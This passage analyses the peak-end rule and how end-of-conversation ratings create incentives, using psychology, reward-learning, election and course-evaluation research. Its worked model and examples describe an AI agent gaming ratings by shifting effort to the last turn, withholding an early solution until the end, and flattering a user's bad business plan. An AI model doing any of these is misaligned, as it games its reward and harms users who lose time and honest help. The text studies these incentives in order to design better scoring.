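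The garage-sale studies also count against the simplest version of the memory account. People overvalued the boxes that started well, but they were worse at remembering which items in them had been valuable. The odds of identifying a valuable item as valuable were 43% lower for early-cluster boxes than for late-cluster ones, so a clear memory of the valuable items cannot be why people overvalued the early boxes. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that early in an episode people attach value to the box as a whole rather than to the separate items. They looked for a trade-off within individuals, where those who overvalued a box most would remember its valuable items worst, but found none.

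Beginnings mattered more in one immediate test and endings in another, possibly because people differed in whether they knew they would have to give a verdict. Psychologists distinguish between judgements people form as they go along and judgements they put together afterwards from memory. Montgomery and Unnava's participants did not know exactly what they would have to judge, so they probably relied on memory, which favours recent events. The garage-sale players were trying to work out which boxes were worth most, so they probably kept a running opinion, and an early opinion can be hard to shift. This can't be the full explanation, because Aldrovandi's participants knew they would rate every list and the last word still affected their ratings. It is also too simple for some money games, because the players' task and the length of the sequence differ from study to study.

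A Cambridge study led by Martin Vestergaard found that people overvalue the final moments of an experience and give less weight to earlier moments, even quite recent ones (Medical Xpress, 2020). The researchers linked this to activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that appears to lower the value people place on experiences that gradually get worse.

Longer delays weaken the peak-end rule, but nobody has established exactly when. The paper on Chinese medicine clinics cites research in which peak and end predicted people's verdicts at first but became less predictive somewhere between three and seven weeks later. People then relied more on general knowledge about the kind of event than on its details. But *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* notes that the results of Fredrickson and Kahneman's film study did not depend on how long people waited to give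 their ratings. For a rating requested as an interaction closes, the effect of long delays matters less than the conflict between the results of immediate tests.

Back (2025) reports that peak and end effects in ratings of well-being depended on whether the question was global or more specific. A pleasant goodbye may therefore raise ratings by different amounts depending on whether users are asked "How was your conversation?" or "Did you get a correct answer?"

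### When people notice the length

Duration neglect has held up better than the end effect, and the pooled estimate of duration's effect on retrospective ratings is close to zero. However, this finding applies to people who judge one episode at a time and have no particular reason to think about its length. Duration neglect mostly disappears when people compare two profiles side by side.

Duration may also affect how people judge an experience when something draws attention to it, according to *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, a study of a word-learning app. A visible timer might do this, or a message telling the user they are ninth in the queue. Familiarity should also make duration matter more, because someone who calls the same helpline every month knows how long a call usually takes and will notice when one takes twice as long, while a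 first-time caller has nothing to compare it with.

Most chatbot ratings have none of these features, so an agent that wastes ten minutes may lose little in its rating, unless the user was in a hurry or the delay made the conversation more irritating by the end.

### How much weight to assume for a conversation

For practical purposes, a simple model of the verdict is enough:

$$\text{verdict} = (1 - w) \times \text{average} + w \times \text{end}$$

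Here w is the weight the ending gets beyond its ordinary share of the average. If w is 0, people average the whole experience. The peak-end rule gives the peak and the end a weight of 0.5 each.

The weekly data give a rough estimate of w for mixed, everyday experience. Dividing the last day's raw coefficient by the sum of all three coefficients gives 0.21 for good feelings and 0 for bad feelings in the US survey, and 0.13 and 0.10 in the student group. A value between 0 and 0.2 is therefore reasonable for a mixed episode, while 0.5 is better suited to short, intense and uniformly unpleasant ones. The model leaves out the peak, which matters when something has gone badly wrong.

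Even with w at 0.2, an agent with limited effort would gain by moving some of it to the end of a conversation. The last day is a seventh of a week, which corresponds to roughly the last three turns of a twenty-turn conversation. Those three turns would carry 32% of the weight instead of 15%, so each would count nearly three times as much as an earlier turn.

Applying these figures to chatbots is a guess. A week is much longer than a conversation, and the garage-sale studies suggest that an immediate rating could reward a strong opening rather than a strong ending. Interaction might also change the effect, although Sinclair and colleagues found no significant difference in how people valued the boxes between a version of their game that emphasised the player's own choices and one that removed them.

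A conversation also differs from all of these episodes because the user can often decide when it ends. People tend to leave when they have what they came for or when they give up, so the last turn partly reflects whether the agent solved the problem. A high correlation between the last turn and the rating would then be a sign of honest work. To measure how much the goodbye itself affects the rating, a developer would have to vary the closing message at random while keeping the rest of the conversation the same.

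## A worked example: what an agent does when only the closing score counts

A small model can show how much effort an agent should save for the end of a conversation, how much the user loses as a result, and whether a different scoring rule would remove the incentive. The model is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

### Two conversations of ten turns

Suppose a user has two ten-turn conversations, and their instant utility at each turn runs from 0, which is neutral, to 10. Conversation A feels like a 6 at every turn. Conversation B feels like a 4 for nine turns and a 9 at the last. A's total is 60 and B's is 45, so A is the better experience. But A's peak and end are both 6, while B's are both 9, so a user who follows the peak-end rule exactly gives A a 6 and B a 9.

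Now suppose the rater gives a weight of m to the average of all ten turns and the remaining 1 − m to the peak-end score. A still gets 6, because its average is also 6. B has an average of 4.5, so its rating is

$$4.5m + 9(1 - m) = 9 - 4.5m$$

which is above 6 whenever m is below 2/3. B can therefore win even when the average makes up more than half of the rating.

B's best turn is also its last, so 1 − m plays the same role here as w, the extra weight on the ending in the previous section. B wins only if w is above 1/3. The weekly surveys suggested a value between 0 and 0.2 for everyday experience, and at 0.2 B scores 5.4 and loses. So in an ordinary conversation, one excellent turn at the end probably wouldn't make up for nine mediocre ones.

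But an agent has more than these two options. It can start from something like A and shift effort to the ending a little at a time, which raises its score however small the extra weight on the ending is.

### Moving effort to the last turn

Give the agent 10 units of effort to spread over ten turns. Effort could be a call-centre worker's attention or the computing time a program spends on each answer. Instant utility at a turn is the square root of the effort spent on it, so each extra unit improves the turn by less than the one before. The user's rating adds up the turns but counts the last one three times:

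$$\text{rating} = \sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2} + \dots + \sqrt{e_9} + 3\sqrt{e_{10}}, \qquad e_1 + \dots + e_{10} = 10$$

A weight of three may sound extreme, but it corresponds to w = 1/6, which is within the range from the weekly surveys.

At the best allocation, the agent can't raise the rating by moving a sliver of effort from one turn to another, so a little more effort must add the same amount to the rating at every turn. For a turn with weight a and effort e, that amount is a/(2√e). Setting it equal to a constant λ gives

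$$\sqrt{e} = \frac{a}{2\lambda}, \qquad \text{so } e \text{ is proportional to } a^2$$

The squared weights are 1 for each of the first nine turns and 9 for the last, for a total of 18. The last turn therefore gets half the effort (9/18).

| | Even effort | Effort that maximises the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on each of the first nine turns | 1 | 0.56 |
| Effort on the last turn | 1 | 5 |
| Instant utility at each of the first nine turns | 1 | 0.75 |
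| Instant utility at the last turn | 1 | 2.24 |
| Rating | 12 | 13.4 |
| Total experience | 10 | 8.9 |

The rating rises by 12% and the user's experience gets 11% worse.

Most of that harm comes from the last few steps of the optimisation. If the agent moves one unit of effort to the last turn, taking it equally from the other nine, the rating rises to 12.7 while total experience falls only to 9.9. This achieves about half of the possible gain in the rating with a tenth of the harm. Taking a little extra care over goodbyes therefore hardly harms the user, but an algorithm that keeps shifting effort until the rating can rise no further does much more harm.

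The result also depends on how quickly extra effort stops helping. If instant utility is effort to the power p, the agent should divide its effort in proportion to each turn's weight raised to the power 1/(1 − p). When p is 1/4, the last turn gets about a third of the effort, and when p is 3/4 it gets 90%. The agent games the rating most aggressively when extra effort on the ending keeps helping. If the rater followed the peak-end rule exactly, the result would be even worse, because the agent would spend all ten units on the last turn and total experience would fall from 10 to 3.2.

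The model treats turns as independent, which makes gaming look easier than it often is. If a good last turn depends on having understood the problem at turn three, the agent has to put effort into turn three as well.

### Optimal endings in services and pricing

Businesses that sell experiences face much the same problem, and researchers in operations management have solved it with more detailed assumptions about memory. In the doctoral dissertation *The Design of Experiential Service Processes*, Das Gupta explicitly sets out to maximise remembered utility.

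Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, assume that customers get used to any level of service and that their memories fade. Under those assumptions, a short experience should get steadily better. A long one should start well, dip, and climb steeply at the end. Most of a long experience should also be spent on the activities with the lowest level of service, because they make the final climb steeper.

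If customers get used to good service, some of the benefit of this design is real, because they enjoy the ending more. Fading memory, by contrast, makes a pleasant first hour count for less in the closing score, even though the hour was just as pleasant at the time.

Li, Dai and Qi (2021), in *A Theory of Interior Peaks*, build on the same model. Let q be the quality of the current activity and b the level the customer has got used to. The customer feels the difference, q − b, while b drifts towards q at a speed α, and memories fade at a speed ω:

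$$\frac{db}{dt} = \alpha(q - b), \qquad \text{remembered utility} = \int_0^T (q - b)\,e^{-\omega(T - t)}\,dt$$

Li and colleagues rewrite this integral as a weighted sum of the activities' qualities, the same form as the rating in the worked example. If all memories fade at the same speed, the best activity never belongs in the middle. But if customers remember the best activity for longer than the others, the middle can be the right place for it. That fits earlier findings from a performing-arts venue and some Super Bowl halftime shows. In 1993, for example, Michael Jackson sang "Billie Jean" second of five songs.

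Two of their other results imply that a designer whose only aim is a good memory may choose a worse activity when a better one is available. When the best activity belongs in the middle, the designer should put a low point immediately before or after it, for contrast. And a designer who can choose which activities to include may do best with the most and least enjoyable ones, leaving out those in between.

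Not all such models favour saving the best for last. *The Engineering of Consumer Experiences Under Affect Assimilation and Quality Contrast* finds that the best activity may belong at the beginning or in the middle when the feeling from one activity carries over into how people experience others. If the designer doesn't know how well each activity will go, it can also help to hold the best one back as a "wild card" in case something goes wrong.

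Saving the best for last is harmless at a concert, since the audience will hear all the songs anyway. But a helpline caller with a broken router wants the solution immediately. An agent that found it at turn two and saved it for turn ten would make the ending better but waste eight turns of the caller's time. This is worse than the shift of effort in the worked example, where the agent has limited effort to allocate, because here the agent already has what the user needs.

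Pricing research also considers repeated dealings. *High-Low Promotion Policies for Peak-End Demand Models* studies shoppers whose demand depends on remembered prices as well as the current one. It shows that a seller should alternate between high and low prices under certain conditions, mainly that the current price affects demand more than past prices and competing products do. Finding the best such schedule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty does little to protect shoppers, because a seller can profit from a good schedule without finding the best one.

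Shoppers who remember a bargain find the usual price less attractive. If chatbot users compare conversations in the same way, a spectacular ending could lower their rating of the next conversation, so an agent with many returning users would gain less from such endings.

Returning users could also switch to a better agent, but they may not if they remember only the high points. Mitsokapas and Harris (2021), in *Decision-making with distorted memory*, simulate someone who repeatedly chooses between two options by comparing the best experience each has ever provided. Every visit to an option is another chance to set a new record, so the choice reinforces itself, and the chooser can get stuck with the option that is worse on average. Some randomness in the choices helps the chooser escape, and for one common type of payoff, a particular amount works best. Getting stuck depends on rare, extremely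 good experiences. When payoffs have an upper limit and the two options are equally good, the chooser eventually goes back to using both.

### Other ways to score a conversation

Changing the scoring rule might remove the incentive to favour the ending, but each alternative creates its own incentive. We can compare them by adding Conversation C, which lasts twenty turns and feels like a 4 throughout.

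| Scoring rule | A: ten turns at 6 | B: nine turns at 4, then a 9 | C: twenty turns at 4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak-end score | 6 | 9 | 4 | B |
| Sum of all turns | 60 | 45 | 80 | C |
| Sum, minus 3 per turn for the user's time | 30 | 15 | 20 | A |
| Average of all turns | 6 | 4.5 | 4 | A |

**The sum** is experienced utility, but it rewards the agent for prolonging a conversation. Every extra turn that scores above zero adds to the total, even if the user would have preferred to be doing something else. Subtracting the value of the user's time elsewhere fixes this, and A then beats C once that value is above 2 per turn. But the agent's developer can't observe that value, which varies by person and by hour.

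The sum also depends on where zero is. One axiom behind Kahneman and colleagues' integral is that adding a neutral stretch leaves an episode's total unchanged, so the scale needs a neutral point. Star ratings don't have an obvious one. If one star counts as +1, a long series of terrible turns adds up to a high score. Setting zero at three stars would make bad turns count against the agent, though the sum would still leave out what else the user could have done with the time.

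Adding up stars also assumes that the steps between them are equal. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), which uses satisfaction scores from real conversations, treats the step from 3 to 4 as the point where an answer becomes acceptable to a particular user, and the step from 4 to 5 as where it becomes excellent. Those steps may differ in size, and users may place them differently. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by converting reported feelings to a common scale before adding them up, which requires someone to work out the conversion.

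**The average** removes the reward for padding. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) averages a rule-based satisfaction score over a session's turns. But an average ignores length, so twenty turns at 6 score the same as ten, even if the extra ten only repeated earlier work. It also rewards stopping while things are going well. A conversation that ends after one turn at 7 scores higher than A does over its ten turns.

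Both the sum and the average require a rating at every turn. People may not want to give that many, but someone else could supply them. In the first colonoscopy study, an observer, rather than the patients, estimated the pain of 53 patients every minute. The peak-end average of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later verdicts. A program could similarly score each turn of a conversation, if its scores are as good as that observer's.

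An agent can also game per-turn ratings by trying to please the user at every step. Suppose a clarifying question lowers the second turn of Conversation A from 6 to 4, but makes each of the remaining eight turns a 7. The total rises from 60 to 66. An agent trained on the sum would ask the question, but one trained to maximise each turn's own score would not. The sum still misses anything that happens after the conversation. For example, if the user shows the agent a bad business plan, praise scores well at that turn and may score well at every turn after it.

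**Randomly timed questions** require much less of the user. Psychologists have long used beepers to ask people at unpredictable moments how they feel. If a chatbot has a one-in-ten chance of asking after each turn, ten times the sum of the answers equals the true total on average. The agent can't tell which turn will count, so it has no reason to favour the last one. In the worked example, it would go back to spreading its effort evenly, and total experience would return to 10.

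A single conversation would produce only about one answer, so this method needs many conversations to give a reliable score. The agent must also have no influence over when the question appears or who answers it. If annoyed users tend to ignore the question, the score reflects only the people who stayed happy. The questions themselves probably do little to distort people's overall judgement, since Kahneman and colleagues cite several experiments in which reporting feelings along the way had little or no effect on it.

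Delaying the rating reduces the extra weight of the last turn, but the garage-sale studies suggest that a cluster of good moments would still stand out wherever it came. The agent could then put its effort into one memorable stretch and neglect the rest of the conversation. Separately, a delay can let the user find out whether the advice worked before giving a rating.

Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an experience lasted and how they felt on average, which they think would produce better estimates of total utility. Multiplying the two answers gives the total. A chatbot already records the duration, so it only needs to ask about the average feeling.

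This corrects for duration neglect but not for the influence of the ending. If the user's estimate of the average follows the peak-end rule, B gets 10 × 9 = 90 and beats both A and C. Multiplying by duration also brings back the reward for prolonging the conversation.

Of these rules, randomly timed questions combined with a penalty for taking up the user's time come closest to rewarding what the user experienced. They also take much more work than collecting one thumbs-up at the end, and the size of the penalty has to be a guess.

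### How reward learning treats a single score

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most research on reward learning assumes, as Christiano and colleagues do, that the rater adds up the value of each step. Bewley and Lecue describe this assumption as a mathematical convenience rather than well-supported psychology.

Researchers still make this assumption. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) have people sort recordings of robots into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They assume that people sort without error by a discounted sum, in which each step counts for a little less than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.95, the tenth step has only 63% of the weight of the first, which is the opposite of giving the ending extra weight. Their method still did better than the earlier rating-based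 method of White and colleagues when people rated two robot tasks. This suggests that a method can work despite a wrong theory of the rater, at least for movements that people can judge at a glance.

An assumption like this is useful because, if a rating could depend on the whole episode in any way, the program might have to try almost every possible episode. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) estimates that this could take roughly A^H samples, where A is the number of actions available at each step and H is the number of steps. With ten possible replies at each of ten turns, that is ten billion conversations. A peak-end model avoids this problem because it adds only a couple of unknown weights to the usual ones.

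Suppose the rater follows the peak-end rule, but the program treats each rating as a sum over turns. The program receives Conversation A (ten adequate turns, rated 6), Conversation B (nine poor turns and one brilliant one, rated 9) and a third conversation (ten poor turns, rated 4). It can divide the credit among the turns in at least two ways.

The program could share each rating equally among the turns and average the shares for each type of turn, as Bewley and Lecue do with their estimates of an episode's worth. An adequate turn then gets 0.60. A poor turn gets 0.9 in each of its nine appearances in B and 0.4 in each of the other ten, which averages 0.64. The program therefore ranks poor turns above adequate ones, because the brilliant ending raised the score of every turn before it. More data would help, and so would a less extreme rater. With w at 1/6, poor turns score below adequate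 ones.

The program could instead look for the rewards that best fit all three ratings. An adequate turn is then worth 0.6, a poor one 0.4 and the brilliant one 5.4. These rewards reproduce the ratings perfectly, but they make the brilliant turn worth nine adequate ones, when it felt only one and a half times as good as one. The program would also predict a score of 54 for ten brilliant turns, which the rater would give a 9.

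Bewley and Lecue tried a fit of this kind before settling on equal shares. They gave it up partly because it assigned extreme rewards to behaviour that appeared only in especially good or bad episodes, even if it lasted just a single step. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) warns more generally that a program can get the totals right but divide them wrongly within an episode, which leads to poor behaviour in new situations. Its solution is to give more credit to the steps the rater probably paid attention to.

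That may predict ratings better, but it might not help the user. If the program learned exactly how much extra weight raters give to the last turn, it would predict their ratings very well, but an agent trained on those predictions would put half its effort into that turn.

The learning algorithm can also introduce a bias towards peaks, even when the rewards are accurate. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) tested a small neural network on two ten-step paths. One gave a reward of 2 at every step, for a total of 20. The other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps, for a total of 16. The network used eligibility traces, a technique for passing credit back to earlier steps. At some settings it valued the second path more highly, because the sudden large reward changed its weights too much at once.

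The problem disappeared when Veselý and colleagues switched to a training method that scales down unusually large updates. Developers of large models usually use such a method already, so this probably causes them little trouble. Veselý and colleagues suggest that the human peak-end rule might have a similar cause, but a small network choosing between two paths is very weak evidence for a claim about human memory.

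### Attempts to correct for the rater

The simplest remedy is to change how people see the behaviour they judge. Bewley and Lecue looped pairs of short videos side by side, with no time limit, so that viewers could watch every part many times. They hoped this would partly counteract the peak-end rule, but they did not test whether it did. Showing both videos at once may help more than looping them, since people rarely choose extra discomfort when they compare two profiles directly. The method suits short clips of robots better than half-hour conversations, and a stranger who replays a conversation can't know how it felt to the user.

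Bewley and Lecue also mention a hypothesis that people partly judge what they expect the agent to do next. If so, giving extra weight to the ending may be sensible, because the latest behaviour is often the best clue to what will follow, and a developer who removed that weight would lose this information.

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, built an idea from the peak-end rule into a learning program. The data were 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm and could interrupt it when they disliked what it was doing. One version of the program assumed that the person thought the robot's behaviour had steadily worsened before the interruption. Another, called "peak-and-drop", assumed that the person thought it had improved up to some point and then worsened.

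In one comparison, the simpler assumption predicted the time until an interruption more accurately than peak-and-drop, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.11 seconds. It was also somewhat better at inferring the person's goal, though that difference was less certain. The result is weak evidence about ratings given at the end of an episode, because people interrupt a robot when things are going badly. But it suggests that adding a peak to a model of human judgement doesn't necessarily improve the model.

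Other researchers have dropped the assumption that a rating is a sum of independent steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists systems with memory, in which the reward for a step can depend on earlier steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) treats the score as a function of the entire episode. The agent's best action may then depend on the episode's history as well as the current situation. With a peak-end rater, for example, an agent that has already produced one outstanding turn gains nothing from a second unless it is even better or comes at the end. Such systems can represent the peak-end rule, but they have the same weakness as any accurate model of a biased rater.

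*B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for programs that learn from comparisons, includes a simulated teacher that gives more weight to the end of a clip. The last step has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. Of the two conversations at the start of this section, this teacher prefers B only if γ is below about 0.6, which gives the last turn at least 40% of the total weight. A developer can use such a teacher to check how badly a training method goes wrong before involving real users.

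The same formula could help correct the bias. In this example, a developer who knew that users counted the last turn three times could use that weight to work backwards from their ratings to the instant utility of each turn. An agent trained on the plain sum of those utilities would spread its effort evenly again. But the developer can't infer the weight from the ratings alone, because a last turn that counts three times has the same effect on the rating as one that was three times as good. To tell them apart, the developer needs some ratings collected during the conversation.

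## People judged at the close: incumbents, teachers and waiters

An agent can exploit an end-of-interaction rating only if the rater gives the ending extra weight and the agent acts on that. Researchers studying human agents have usually examined these two conditions separately. Political scientists have measured how much recent events sway voters, and economists have looked for governments that arrange good news before elections. Smaller experiments with students and restaurant customers test whether a treat just before an evaluation improves it.

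### How voters weigh a four-year term

In American presidential elections, the governing party's result closely follows the economy in the election year and has little to do with the three years before. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Healy and Lenz (2014) cite landslide wins in the boom years 1964 and 1984 and heavy defeats in the recession years 1980 and 2008.

Political scientists had two standard explanations: voters might forget the early years, or they might regard the last year as the best evidence, since a new government's policies take time to work. Healy and Lenz tested both in *Substituting the End for the Whole* (2014), using more than two dozen surveys and experiments from 2010 to 2012.

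They first asked people how they judged a president's economic record. Most said they gave all four years roughly equal weight, with slightly more on recent ones. If voters deliberately treated the last year as the best evidence, they would presumably have said so.

Healy and Lenz then showed people graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term and asked for an overall rating. The graph of Jimmy Carter's term showed higher total growth than the graph of Bill Clinton's first term, but participants consistently rated Clinton's much more highly because its final year was better. Participants could see all four years and didn't know whose record it was, so neither forgetting nor party loyalty can explain the result.

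Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, attributes the mistake to what Kahneman calls attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Voters want to know how much the economy grew over the whole term, but news reports rarely give that figure, so voters use recent growth instead.

This explanation suggests a simple remedy, which is to tell people the total growth over the term. When Healy and Lenz did this, the extra weight on the last year disappeared. People who have a poor memory or prefer a strong finish should not change their minds so easily.

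The researchers also varied how they expressed the yearly figures. sciencehabit, a contributor to the news site Slashdot, gives the example of average incomes of $32,400, $33,100 and $33,800 in successive years. The incomes rise steadily, but expressed as growth rates of 2.2% and then 2.1%, they seem to show a slight decline. Someone who looks only at the final number can judge the whole period much better from incomes, because the last income includes all the earlier growth, which the last growth rate leaves out.

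Outside the laboratory, Lenz estimated the weights from a poll he described for YouGov (2012), a polling company. Respondents rated the economy since 2008 on a four-point scale, then separately for 2009, 2010, 2011 and "these days". With the other periods held constant, a one-point rise in the rating for "these days" went with a rise of 0.44 in the overall rating, compared with 0.15 for 2011.

If 2009 and 2010 counted about as much as 2011, the most recent period made up roughly half of the total weight instead of a quarter. That makes w about one third in the earlier simple model of the verdict, more than the weekly mood surveys suggested. In the effort model, an agent facing such a rater would put three quarters of its effort into the last of the four years.

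The poll probably overstates the bias. Some people may have taken "these days" to cover much of Obama's presidency, and their overall opinion of the economy could influence their rating of the present, as well as the reverse. Lenz found the same pattern after adjusting for party and approval of Obama, but that doesn't rule out either problem. The experiments with graphs are better evidence that the ending causes the verdict, although the participants hadn't lived through the economy they were judging.

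### Keeping or replacing a paid incumbent

Voters in real elections can have good reasons to care about recent events. Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, removed those reasons by turning the election into a game played for money. In each round, an "allocator", standing in for the incumbent, paid the participant. Some allocators paid more than others on average, but the payments also varied by chance. After a series of rounds, the participant chose whether to keep the allocator or replace it for the rest of the game.

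Every round was equally informative about the allocator's generosity, so the sensible strategy was to judge the allocator by its average payment so far. Huber and colleagues told participants to weigh all rounds equally and gave them a financial reason to do so.

They ran three experiments with this game, each designed to bring out a different mistake:

- **Late notice of the election.** Some participants learned about the coming choice well in advance and others only shortly before it. Those with late notice gave recent payments too much weight compared with the allocator's overall record.
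- **An irrelevant lottery.** Participants won or lost money in a lottery that had nothing to do with the allocator. The result still affected whether they kept it.
- **Persuasion.** Some participants read a message that encouraged them to think about recent performance. They gave it more weight, although doing so was against their interests.

The likely reason is that people who learned about the choice late had not been forming an opinion of the allocator as they went, so they had to judge it from memory, which gives more weight to the last few payments. Ratings should therefore depend more on the ending when the request comes without warning than when the rater expects it.

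The persuasion experiment suggests a tactic that the effort model left out. An agent whose last year went well can draw attention to that year, as a politician can with a slogan. This increases the weight people give the ending without improving the ending itself.

These experiments isolate the rater almost perfectly, but they don't test exploitation, because the allocator had no strategy and didn't save its generous payments for the rounds before the vote.

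### Voters who looked further back

Other experiments suggest that voters are less short-sighted than this. Hart and Matthews argue that earlier studies interfered with how people normally combine information over time into an opinion. In eleven experiments that let participants do this freely, the researchers still found a clear recency effect, but little support for "blind retrospection", the idea that voters reward and punish governments without much thought. LSE's *When evaluating a president's economic performance, voters look across their entire record* (2016) bases the conclusion in its title on a survey that randomly varied the period people had to assess.

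The most serious challenge comes from *Digging into the Pocketbook* (Healy, Persson and Snowberg, 2017), which matched a survey about Sweden's 2010 election with official records of each household's income over the previous four years. It also repeated the Healy and Lenz experiment on Swedish voters, who made the same mistake as Americans.

The income records, however, showed that changes in a household's income during the government's *first* year had the most influence on how its members voted. A centre-right coalition had won the 2006 election and soon afterwards introduced a large tax cut for people in work. Voters rewarded the coalition for the tax cut much more than they punished it for income changes in its second and third years, during the recession.

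Healy and colleagues conclude that these voters were not short-sighted. They may be right, but the voters did not weigh the four years equally either. The tax cut was the government's main economic policy, and anyone who received it knew the government was responsible. The cut may have stood out in memory for the same reason that the peak of an experience does. The study also covers only one election, and many of its results are based on about a quarter of the 2,736 people interviewed.

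How much raters rely on the last year depends on what else they know. People looking at an unfamiliar graph rely on it, but people judging their own finances have other information and can tell a change that the government caused from one that it didn't.

### Do governments time the economy?

The economist William Nordhaus's 1975 paper *The Political Business Cycle* is the classic account of how a government would exploit forgetful voters. In his model, voters dislike both unemployment and inflation. A government can reduce unemployment quickly by stimulating the economy, but this pushes up prices. People then expect more inflation, and those expectations keep prices rising later.

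In a simple version, let u be unemployment, π inflation and v the inflation that people expect. Then

$$\pi = a - bu + v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \gamma(\pi - v)$$

where γ is the speed at which expectations catch up with events. The government wants to maximise its support at an election at time T:

$$\text{support} = \int_0^T (-u^2 - c\pi)\,e^{-\mu(T-t)}\,dt$$

Here a, b and c are constants, and μ is the speed at which voters forget. This is the same kind of fading memory that Li, Dai and Qi assumed for concert audiences. The government's best plan is

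$$u(t) = u(T)\left[1 + \gamma\,\frac{e^{\mu(T-t)} - 1}{\mu}\right]$$

so unemployment starts high and falls steadily until election day.

Suppose the term lasts four years, unemployment is 4% at the election and γ is 0.1 per year. If μ is 0.5, so that an event loses about 40% of its weight each year, unemployment should start at 9.1%. If voters forget nothing, μ is 0, the formula simplifies to 1 + γ(T − t), and unemployment should start at 5.6%.

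It still falls in the second case, even though these voters have perfect memories. The government gains from stimulus just before an election because unemployment falls immediately, while most of the resulting inflation arrives after the vote, outside the period that voters are judging. Forgetting makes the cycle larger, but a cycle in the economic figures would not by itself prove that voters forget.

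Nordhaus looked for the pattern in nine countries over the period 1947 to 1972. It was clear in Germany, New Zealand and the United States, faint in France and Sweden, and absent in Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain.

Later tests mostly did not support the model. Alesina and Roubini (1992), in *Political Cycles in OECD Economies*, examined 18 rich countries and did not find the regular pre-election rise in growth and fall in unemployment that the model predicts. They did find that inflation tended to rise after elections. A government may therefore try to stimulate the economy before an election but fail to do so in time.

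Governments have much more control over their own spending than over unemployment, so researchers looked at budgets. Brender and Drazen (2005), in *Political Budget Cycles in New Versus Established Democracies*, studied 68 democracies and found larger deficits in election years. The pattern disappeared when they excluded countries holding their first few elections after becoming democratic.

Their 2008 follow-up, *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?*, found no group of countries in which election-year deficits helped leaders win. In established democracies, deficits reduced a leader's chances of reelection. Voters there seem to notice and dislike this kind of manipulation, which gives governments a good reason not to try it.

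In Russia's regions around 2000, by contrast, Akhmedov and Zhuravskaya's *Opportunistic Political Cycles* (2004) found large increases in spending just before regional elections, followed by cuts soon afterwards. The increases improved governors' chances of re-election, and they were smaller where the media were freer and government was more open. The study used monthly figures; yearly ones would have hidden much of this pattern, because a rise before a vote and a fall after it can cancel out. It is some of the best evidence for the whole chain because it links the timing of the spending to both the election and its result.

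Some individual cases also show a fairly clear motive. ScienceBlog's *Presidential voters' myopia on the U.S. economy* recounts how President Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the head of the Federal Reserve, to stimulate the economy in 1971 and 1972. Nixon won the 1972 election easily, and high inflation followed. It is harder to say how much the pressure on Burns contributed to either result, because Nixon might well have won anyway and a sharp rise in oil prices in late 1973 also drove up inflation.

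The Swedish coalition introduced its most popular economic policy at the start of its term, the opposite of the best timing in Nordhaus's model, and voters apparently still gave it credit four years later. If voters remember a policy like that, a government has little to gain by saving it for the end.

### Harm without any manipulation

Voters can lose out even if no government times economic growth to coincide with elections. Healy and Lenz note that whether the economy grows or shrinks in a given year is mostly luck. They borrow a comparison with musical chairs from the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, since the winner depends on the state of the economy at the time of the election.

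If each year's growth is the government's own contribution plus an independent piece of luck, the random error in an average of n years is proportional to 1/√n, so judging a government by one year instead of four doubles the error. Voters become more likely to dismiss a good government that had a bad final year and to keep a poor one that got lucky.

ScienceBlog reports an estimate that voters who took all four years into account would have elected a different president in 1952, 1968 and 2000. Such estimates depend on a statistical model of how people vote, and the 2000 election was so close that almost any change could have reversed it. But even if the estimate is wrong about those elections, a biased score is a worse guide to quality, whether or not anyone is gaming it.

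Healy and Lenz worry that short-sighted voters will tend to elect the leaders who are best at manipulating the economy, rather than those who are best at running it. This can happen without any leader changing their behaviour, as long as those who favour a strong finish, for whatever reason, are re-elected more often. The same concern applies to any system that selects agents by their ratings.

### Chocolate before the evaluation form

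University students usually rate a course near its end, and the ratings can affect a teacher's pay or promotion. Youmans and Jee (2007), in *Fudging the Numbers*, tested whether offering students chocolate could change the ratings. An experimenter who had no part in the teaching visited six discussion groups to hand out evaluation forms. In three of the groups, he offered chocolate first. Those students gave their courses higher ratings on average.

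The chocolate came from a stranger, so the students had no obvious reason to repay their teacher for it. A better mood is the more likely explanation. As with the lottery in Huber and colleagues' game, something pleasant but irrelevant made people kinder to whoever they were judging. With only six groups, though, a difference between a few of the classes could have produced the result.

Hessler and colleagues (2018) reported a larger experiment in *Availability of Cookies During an Academic Course Session Affects Evaluation of Teaching*. They randomly divided 118 third-year medical students into 20 groups for a session on emergency medicine. Ten groups had free access to 500 grams of chocolate biscuits, and the other ten had none. The content and teachers were the same. Afterwards, 112 students filled in a form with 38 questions.

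| Average score | With biscuits | Without biscuits | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 113.4 | 109.2 | 0.68 |
| Course material | 10.1 | 8.4 | 0.66 |
| Whole form | 224.5 | 217.2 | 0.51 |

Students given biscuits even rated the course material higher, though it was identical. The difference across the whole form was about 3%, but teachers' ratings tend to be close together, so a few points can move a teacher far up a ranking.

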